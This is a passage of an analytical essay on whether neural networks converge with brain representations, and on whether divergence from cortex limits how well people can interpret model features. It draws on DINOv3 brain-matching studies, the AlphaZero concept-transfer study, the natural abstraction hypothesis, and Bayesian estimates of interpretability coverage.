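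Comparing ready-made networks also makes it hard to tell why the match changes, because they usually differ in size, data and training method together. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence Between Brains and DINOv3*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training versions of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, that differed in one respect at a time. They fitted linear maps from each model's activity to brain scans of eight people and to recordings of the magnetic fields from brain activity in four people.

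Across four models, the match with the brain improved slightly with each increase in size. The correlation between predicted and actual scan responses, averaged across voxels, was 0.096 for a model with 21 million parameters, 0.101 for 86 million, 0.105 for 300 million and 0.107 for 1.1 billion. A fiftyfold increase in size therefore raised the score by about 11%, and the last step added the least. The average is low partly because it includes many voxels that the models predict poorly. In the best voxel the correlation was about 0.45. Most of the gain was in higher areas, including parts of the prefrontal cortex, with little in V1. In a separate analysis, a model with 7 billion parameters ended at about 0.09, below the smallest of the four, though the two analyses may not be comparable.

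Training made a bigger difference. The 7-billion-parameter model's score started at 0.03 and reached half of its final value in roughly the first 2% of training. The match with early visual areas developed first, and the match with prefrontal areas took far longer. A model therefore gets most of its resemblance to the brain's early visual areas from a small part of its training.

Raugel and colleagues also trained three copies of the 300-million-parameter model on 10 million images each. One copy was trained on photographs centred on human life, another on satellite pictures, and the third on microscope images of cells. All three came to resemble the brain more with training, but the copy trained on human-centred photographs scored highest in every area they studied, including V1. They acknowledge that this may be because the people in the scanner were looking at similar photographs. Even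 so, the result suggests that a model's match with the brain depends on the kind of images it is trained on as well as how much it has learned. That fits Huh and colleagues' caveat that systems with different information cannot fully converge.

These results are compatible with the finding about IT. DINOv3 learns without object labels, and a scan pools many cells, so larger models could predict scans better even if becoming more accurate at naming objects made models worse at predicting IT cells. The DINOv3 study also measured only how well models predict the brain, not how well the brain predicts models. A larger model could predict the brain slightly better while the brain predicted a smaller share of the model, and that share is the relevant measure for units without counterparts in the brain.

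### Language models and brain scans of language

López-Cardona and colleagues asked whether the factors that Huh and colleagues credit with convergence also improve the match between language models and brain scans. Several of the studies they review suggest that model size does. Antonello and colleagues found that prediction improves with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Lei and colleagues and Gao and colleagues also found a closer match in larger models.

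Lin and colleagues reached a different conclusion when they compared trained models with untrained ones of the same architecture and width. After they controlled for the number of dimensions, the benefit of size shrank or reversed. A wider layer gives a linear map more inputs, so the map can fit brain responses better even if the model has learned nothing more that is relevant to them. Extra width might also explain the small gains from size in DINOv3.

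The match with brains may also level off after relatively little training. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, an amount they consider realistic for a developing child, already matched the brain nearly as well as models trained on billions. Further improvement in predicting the next word did not improve the match. If that holds more widely, these scans cannot detect most of what a large language model learns.

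According to the platonic hypothesis, training on a broader range of tasks should also improve the match with brains, but the results conflict. Aw and colleagues tested 25 models and found that training to follow instructions, which covers many kinds of task, improved the match by 6% on average. Gao and colleagues found no significant benefit once they compared models of equal size.

López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports a closer match in larger and more capable models, but that neither size nor prediction fully explains it. Their conclusion seems too strong given Lin and colleagues' control. The studies they review mostly used models such as GPT-2, OPT and Llama, and the newest studies are from 2025, so extending the trend to current models assumes that it keeps the same form well beyond the range tested.

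### Shared geometry across people

The natural reference point for how well models match brains is how well brains match each other. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla, 2026) tested the match between brains without giving its method any images that two people had both seen.

The researchers used scans of eight people. For each person, they trained an encoder to turn a scan into a shorter list of numbers that stayed stable when the person saw the same photograph again. Each person's lists form a cloud of points. The researchers looked for a rotation (or reflection) that would lay one person's cloud over another's, using only the shapes of the clouds. They then combined these rotations so that all eight people shared one set of coordinates.

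They tested this on 515 photographs that everyone had seen, none of which they had used to train the encoders or find the rotations. When they took one person's response to a photograph and found the nearest response from someone else, it belonged to the same photograph 82% of the time, compared with 0.2% by chance. Since rotations leave distances unchanged, this is good evidence that people share much of their representational geometry. But a correlation of 0.63 between two people's sets of distances suggests that the distances are not identical.

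Marcos-Manchón and colleagues also mapped four networks onto each person's responses, this time letting the method learn from matched images. A map restricted to a near-rotation found the right photograph at most 29% of the time, and a more flexible linear map at most 51%. People therefore resembled each other more than these networks resembled them. The comparison somewhat favours the match between people, because the same type of encoder prepared everyone's scans, while the study used only the networks' final layers. People also share anatomy and much of their experience, so a common geometry among them doesn't show that a very different learner would arrive at it. The networks were not a series of increasing capability, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gap narrows as models become more capable.

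### Models trained on brain recordings

*The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) plots similarity against capability for 14 models from five families, each trained on EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp. The paper compares these models with each other, so its results don't directly measure how well they match brains, even though they learned from brain recordings.

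The recordings came from six people watching a television series. Waehner and colleagues defined capability as how well a model's activity could predict standard EEG measures, such as the power in each frequency band. Within each family, the more capable models were more similar to models from other families, as measured by both shared neighbours and CKA. The number of parameters did not consistently predict similarity. Some of the link between capability and similarity may follow from how capability was defined, because two models that both represent the power in each frequency band will resemble each other for that reason alone.

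EEG changes smoothly over time, so moments close together look alike in any model. Estimating chance by shuffling the moments would destroy this smoothness and make the chance level too low, so Waehner and colleagues instead shifted one recording in time against the other. In one family of models, the overlap between the models' neighbours and DINOv2's rose with model size, and the raw scores alone would have suggested convergence. But the chance level rose at a similar rate, so there was no consistent increase relative to chance.

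The more capable EEG models were closer to language models in CKA but not consistently closer to vision models, and neighbour overlap showed no consistent trend with either. Gröger and colleagues had instead found that the trend in neighbour overlap persisted while the trend in CKA largely disappeared. A study of 14 models and six people is too small to overturn that result, but it is a reason to doubt that local similarity, rather than global, is always what increases with capability.

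### Single units and cells

Nobody seems to have measured whether more capable models have more units with a matching brain cell. Huh and colleagues cite the "Rosetta Neurons" of Dravid and colleagues, units that respond to the same pattern in a range of vision models, but they report no trend with capability. The closest evidence is de Varda and colleagues' finding that the advantage of native axes grows during training, but this comes from comparing Pythia models with each other rather than with brains. Mahner and colleagues found that neither size nor accuracy predicted how universal a vision model's dimensions were, though these dimensions were directions, not single units.

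In theory, the share of units that match brain cells could rise or fall as models become more capable. In Yamins and Nayebi's bound, harder tasks raise the guaranteed share and wider layers lower it, and more capable models usually have both. The bound also assumes that the model and the brain perform the same task. A model that learns to write software or prove theorems fits that assumption less well, because no visual cortex does either.

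Researchers could use the DINOv3 models to test directly whether the number of matching units and the surplus grow together as a vision model gets larger, because several of these models differ in size and little else. They could run the rotation test on each model against single-cell recordings from IT, and use the same recordings to predict the model's units.

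## Whether divergence from cortex makes a model's concepts less human

If larger vision models turned out to have more and more units that brain cells neither match nor predict, one might expect people to understand less and less of what goes on inside advanced models. The reasoning has five steps:

1. A unit in the model has no biological counterpart.
2. The feature it carries is therefore absent from cortex.
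3. Features are therefore not universal.
4. People therefore cannot interpret the features that cortex lacks.
5. Human concepts will therefore fail to cover the internals of stronger models.

Each inference in this list can fail. Coverage might still be low, but for reasons that have little to do with the missing cell.

### From a missing cell to a missing feature

Any apparent divergence from cortex is uncertain, because recordings can easily miss the relevant cells, and the brain could represent the feature as a direction in the activity of many cells.

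Much of the evidence comes from the visual cortex, but people use other parts of the brain to understand the world too. A language model unit that responded to any mention of a mortgage would have no counterpart in macaque IT, but it would still be one of the model's easier units to describe.

If a feature really were absent from every human brain, that would be evidence against strong universality but not against the weak form. We could infer little from it about how many other features are absent.

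### Understanding features that the brain lacks

The step from "cortex lacks this feature" to "people cannot interpret it" matters most for coverage, but I think it is the weakest, because it assumes that people can only understand features their own brains use. Biologists cannot see ultraviolet light, but they can describe the ultraviolet markings on a petal and test how bees respond to them. Researchers also worked out that small networks add hours on a clock by combining rotations, although people don't do it that way in their heads.

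In vision, Schubert and colleagues understood the high-low frequency detectors years before anyone described the similar cells in mice. A feature's presence in cortex therefore doesn't make it understood either. All four combinations occur:

| | People can describe it | Nobody has yet described it well |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be in cortex | Edge and curve detectors | Whatever drives the many V4 cells that digital twins predict poorly |
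| Not known to be in cortex | High-low frequency detectors in 2021 | Many dimensions that few vision models share |

Widely shared features do tend to be more readable. In Mahner and colleagues' study, raters could make no sense of 78% of the least universal dimensions but only 4% of the most universal, and models with more universal dimensions also predicted IT better. A missing counterpart is therefore some evidence that a feature will be hard to read, but this is only a tendency, and the five-step argument relies on it as a rule.

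### Three meanings of "human-interpretable"

A feature may correspond to a concept that people already have, such as a curve or a dog. If only such features counted as interpretable, the high-low frequency detectors would not have qualified in 2021, because they surprised the people who found them.

People can also combine familiar concepts into a new description of a feature, such as "fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other." *High-Low Frequency Detectors* presents this example as evidence that researchers can understand unintuitive features.

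Sometimes people have to learn a new concept. A medical student may need to see hundreds of scans to recognise a tumour reliably, and may never be able to say exactly which signs they rely on.

Coverage includes all three, but they require very different amounts of effort. If a model has a million features and each takes a page to describe, reading the descriptions at two minutes a page would take about 33,000 hours, or roughly 17 years of full-time work. Coverage would be 100%, but nobody would have read the whole explanation. If the explanation requires new concepts, readers also need time to learn them, and some may not succeed.

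Divergence from cortex matters most for the concepts people already have, because many everyday concepts probably depend on what human perception makes stand out. It is much less clear that divergence limits the concepts people can learn or piece together.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became stronger than any human chess player by playing against itself. It saw no human games, and its training did not reward it for representing chess as people do. Even so, McGrath and colleagues found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) that they could accurately predict many human chess concepts from its network's activity.

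Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players did not already have. AlphaZero combines a network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, Schut and colleagues took the continuation that the search preferred and several that it rejected. They then looked for a direction *v* in the network's activity such that

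v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every move *t*, where z⁺ₜ is a layer's activity along the preferred continuation and z⁻ₜ is its activity along a rejected one. Many directions may satisfy this, so they chose the one with the smallest total of absolute weights, which favours directions that involve few units. When a plan worked by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training, they used only positions where two versions of it, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move.

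Fewer than 2% of the resulting candidates passed the next two stages. Schut and colleagues first checked whether an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet know each concept could learn it. They trained this version on positions that illustrated the concept and tested it on new ones, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then tested whether the remaining concepts were new to people by trying to rebuild each direction from the patterns of activity that human games produced, and then from those that AlphaZero's games produced. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better reconstruction, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

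Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions in some form of chess, then tried to learn 13 of these concepts. Each player first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

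| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two. One of the learned concepts involved a bishop move that looked like a waste of time. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to a natural square, whereas AlphaZero first used it to provoke Black into pushing a pawn and then moved it back to that square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which in one continuation made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

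AlphaZero's play was new here partly because it combined two old ideas, provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens. Schut and colleagues suspect that people and AlphaZero differ partly in which concepts they treat as relevant to a position. Their earlier preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes a case in which the lesson seems to have failed. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed its move in a new puzzle afterwards, where AlphaZero gained space instead of trying to win back material.

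The evidence for learning is weaker than it looks from the totals. No comparison group of players studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, although Schut and colleagues made that comparison when they taught the earlier version of the program. The grandmasters may therefore have learned only to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it less likely with players who already search for hidden ideas. They also report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. Given how many concepts' scores rose and how many fell, the ordinary standard error across 13 concepts would be at least 0.3. The gain would then be at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than the 7 implied by the reported figure.

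Selection is a bigger limitation for estimating what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. The grandmasters saw only concepts that another network had been able to learn. The discarded 97.6% doesn't give the unlearnable share either, because many of those candidates may have been familiar concepts or have applied to only one position. The study does provide an example of people apparently learning features that human play had not produced. It didn't need brain recordings, and searching for matching cells would not have made the concepts easier to learn.

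### Whether people need new words

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) cite the chess study, which Kim also worked on, as evidence that a machine's concepts can be alien but learnable. They assume that humans and machines have different concepts, and conclude that people need new words for the machines' concepts.

One of their reasons is that familiar labels hide differences. OpenAI found a unit in a language model whose activity tracked whether text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". The label encourages people to assume that the unit responds to what they would call sentiment. A new word would remind them that the match is probably imperfect in ways nobody has explored. The animal dimension in VGG-16 had this problem, since it also responded to cages.

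New words can also set a useful level of detail. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would rarely be useful, while a word as general as "thing" conveys almost nothing. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people keep words between these extremes, and that explanations of networks should use such words too.

They also reply to the view that people already have all the words they need. They accept that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, but think many descriptions would be too long to use. Someone who had to explain what a house was each time would struggle to discuss houses, let alone houseboats. This argument is about convenience, and it is compatible with high coverage, because people can understand a feature if a long description of it exists. A new word makes the feature easier to discuss.

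Hewitt and colleagues' reply to the idea that scale will close the gap is more of a threat to coverage. They note that a meaningless change to a prompt can drastically alter a model's response, and that nobody knows how to reason about why. They also expect superhuman systems to widen the gap, because such systems can do things that people can't. But superhuman performance doesn't always require concepts that people lack. A calculator uses no such concepts, yet it multiplies faster than anyone. Schut and colleagues point out that superhuman performance can come from computing power alone, or from new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge.

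Hewitt and colleagues tested a simple form of their proposal by adding new words to a language model's vocabulary and training only the lists of numbers that represent those words. One word let users control the length of responses, another made responses more varied, and a third stood for the model's own notion of a good response. The first two mainly help people convey their concepts to a model. The third helps convey a model's concept to people, which is the direction that matters for coverage, but Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that being able to name a concept is not the same as understanding it. In the chess study, the grandmasters seem to have learned from examples without any new words.

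### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect that people could learn most of a model's concepts. It holds that a small amount of information about a system is usually enough to predict its effects on things far away, and that many kinds of learner, including humans, converge on the same summaries. For example, a gear contains a vast number of atoms, but predicting what the rest of the gearbox will do mostly requires knowing how fast the gear is turning. If most useful concepts are like this, an advanced model may have concepts that are new to people, but people could probably learn all but a few of them.

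Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent's concepts are guaranteed to translate into another's. They consider two ideal reasoners that make the same predictions about an environment but may explain them with different hidden variables. The gear shows the basic argument. Let Λ be its speed, and let X₁ and X₂ be the motions of two distant patches of it. Λ has two important properties:

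- Either patch is enough to work out Λ.
- Once Λ is known, neither patch gives any further information about the other.

Now suppose the second reasoner uses another variable, Λ′, that also accounts for everything the patches have in common, so that X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ′. Λ can be determined from either X₁ or X₂ alone. Because the two are independent given Λ′, they can always yield the same value of Λ only if Λ′ already fixes that value. Λ is therefore a function of Λ′, so the second reasoner's variable contains all the information in the first's. Wentworth and Lorell prove that versions of this result hold when the conditions are only approximately true, and that without further assumptions no more general conditions would guarantee a translation.

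The main criticism of the research programme is that its theorems prove much less than the broad claim. They apply only to reasoners that already make the same predictions, and a model and a person often don't. They also show that a translation exists, but not that anyone could find it. An encrypted file can contain the same information as the original, but recovering the original without the key could take impractically long. Similarly, if a network stores a familiar concept in a tangled enough form, people may never recognise it.

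As with native axes, what two descriptions share depends on how one divides the system into parts. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. One can tell which side from either particle's position, so the side meets the first condition. If one instead describes the system by the midpoint between the particles and the distance between them, the side no longer meets that condition, because the distance gives no information about it.

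People who defend the hypothesis sometimes cite neuroscience. Jan Kirchner, in *Neuroscience and Natural Abstractions*, points out that cells tuned to particular orientations occur in fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques. He also describes substantial variation between species, such as whether these cells form pinwheels, in which the preferred angle changes around a central point. He concludes that universality applies to broad principles and not to exact copies of each feature. That is reasonable, but if only broad principles have to recur, finding or failing to find a matching unit is hardly evidence either way. Orientation is also very different from the concepts that people would need in order to follow an advanced model's reasoning.

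*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) proposes the weaker claim that learners converge when they face similar data and pressures, but that the resemblance may depend on details of their design and disappear when those change. It draws an analogy with sharks and dolphins, which evolved similar shapes because both had to swim fast. Most of the evidence for natural abstractions and for the platonic hypothesis fits this claim equally well.

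Its main example is work by Fort and colleagues on image classifiers. Ordinary classifiers label normal photographs as people do, but a barely visible change can make them label an apple a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once. These classifiers were harder to fool, and the changes that did fool them made sense to people. For instance, the change that turned a cloud into a mountain added a dark outline and used the white of the cloud as snow. The new design made the classifiers' concepts more human, so a change in the other direction can presumably make them less human. Models that engineers train differently may therefore not be as readable as today's.

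### From a match to good coverage

A match between a network unit and a brain cell does not by itself show that human concepts cover the network's features well. That conclusion also requires that the network and the brain share most of their other features, that people have concepts for the shared features, and that the same holds for stronger models.

A match between a network unit and a brain cell may be looser than it looks, as it is between high-low frequency detectors and bipartite cells. One match is also weak evidence about the rest of a network, because researchers often look for units that resemble known cells and may overlook those that don't.

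People do not automatically have concepts for what their own brain cells respond to. Nobody can find out by introspection what drives a cell in V4. Ding and colleagues needed elaborate experiments to describe the bipartite cells in mice, and they had far better access to those cells than anyone has to their own. A match does give researchers a second place to study the feature. A description that works for the unit may suggest experiments on the cell, and vice versa.

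The last step fails if the match holds only under the tested conditions. For example, the ordinary classifiers that Fort and colleagues set out to improve would have passed a test on normal photographs. Many of the best-established matches also involve early vision, where features are simple, so they provide little evidence about whether people will understand the features of a model that plans or reasons.

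Even a full catalogue of a network's features and circuits might not be enough to understand it. Hewitt and colleagues compare such a catalogue with the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have mapped all of the worm's neural connections but still cannot explain everything it does. Identifying most of a model's features would help people understand it, but they would also need to know how the features work together.

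### What readable features leave out

Coverage also depends on how completely the tools for finding features capture a layer's activity. An SAE reconstructs that activity with some error, and the features people try to interpret leave out whatever falls into the error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an SAE accounts for 80% of the variance in a layer, and that people can describe the features responsible for 90% of that. They can then describe at most 72% of the layer's variance, although someone who looked only at the features would report 90%.

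Features with little variance can matter just as much to the output as those with more, as they did in the networks that Lampinen and colleagues discuss, so 72% of the variance is not the same as 72% of what the model computes. The missing 28% might be mostly noise, or it might contain the hardest and most important computations. Some of the readable features may also be products of the SAE.

A more informative test would keep only the part of the model's activity that people can describe, feed it back into the model and measure how much of its performance remains. The tasks would have to include difficult ones, because a model might still write ordinary sentences well after losing everything it needs to check a proof, and an average over everyday text would barely show the loss.

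This kind of measurement gives direct evidence about coverage and requires no brain data. If most of a model's performance survived, finding many units without matching cells would be no reason to doubt that people could understand the model, but if little survived, even many matches would offer little reassurance that they could.

### How far a missing match should move a forecast

Bayes' rule makes it possible to compare these kinds of evidence. Let "high coverage" mean that people can describe at least 80% of an advanced model's features, and suppose that someone gives this a probability of 0.6. After a new observation, the probability becomes

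P(high coverage | observation) = 0.6a / (0.6a + 0.4b),

where *a* is the chance of the observation if coverage is high and *b* is its chance if coverage is low. All the values below are invented.

| Observation | *a* | *b* | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unit has no matching cell | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| A unit has a matching cell | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.69 |
| A feature is still unmatched and unreadable after disentangling | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.23 |

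Failing to find a matching cell lowers the probability that coverage is high only modestly. Such failures are fairly common whether or not people can understand the model, because recordings miss cells and units mix features. A feature that is both unmatched and unreadable lowers the probability much more, because researchers have already separated it from the features it was mixed with and tried to describe it. Such features should be rare if coverage is high.

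Most of the larger drop comes from the failure to read the feature. Suppose that 12% of disentangled features would be unreadable if coverage were high and 55% if it were low. Finding an unreadable feature would then lower the probability of high coverage from 0.6 to 0.25, and learning that the feature also had no biological counterpart would lower it only to 0.23. These numbers are invented, and others would divide the effect differently, but readability is part of the definition of coverage, whereas a match with cortex is at best a sign of it.

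Applying the first row of the table again for every unmatched unit would be a mistake, because the units might all lack a match for the same reason, such as a small sample of cells or a set of images that failed to excite the right ones. In that case the second unit adds little evidence to the first, and the tenth adds almost nothing, yet treating all ten as independent would bring the probability below 3%. Ten matches are not independent evidence either if researchers found them by looking for units that resemble known cells.

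### Work that visual cortex does not do

The invented values for a missing cell assume that visual cortex is a sensible place to look for a counterpart. For an image classifier it is. The most advanced models also write software and do research mathematics, and visual cortex does neither. Suppose a model has a feature for whether a step in a proof relies on a lemma that nobody has proved. No one would expect to find a matching cell in V1 or IT, however easy the feature was to understand. The chance of finding no match might be 0.99 whether coverage is high or low, and the formula then gives

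0.6 × 0.99 / (0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.99) = 0.6.

A model's divergence from cortex is not evidence that its concepts are less human. Recordings from other parts of the human brain might be more relevant, but current scans average over far too many cells to show whether a single cell responds to unproved lemmas.

Mathematicians would be a better reference than cortex. Researchers could adapt the chess study by showing mathematicians examples that strongly activate a feature, then asking them to predict how it will respond to new ones. A control group, which the chess study lacked, could study examples from unrelated features. The features should include a random sample as well as those that seem teachable, so that the results can be used to estimate coverage.

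Reading a model's proofs would not be enough, because a proof can be correct and clear in every line while the features that led the model to try that approach remain obscure. Similarly, the grandmasters in the chess study could follow AlphaZero's moves once they saw them, but finding such moves in new positions was harder, and they still missed more than half.
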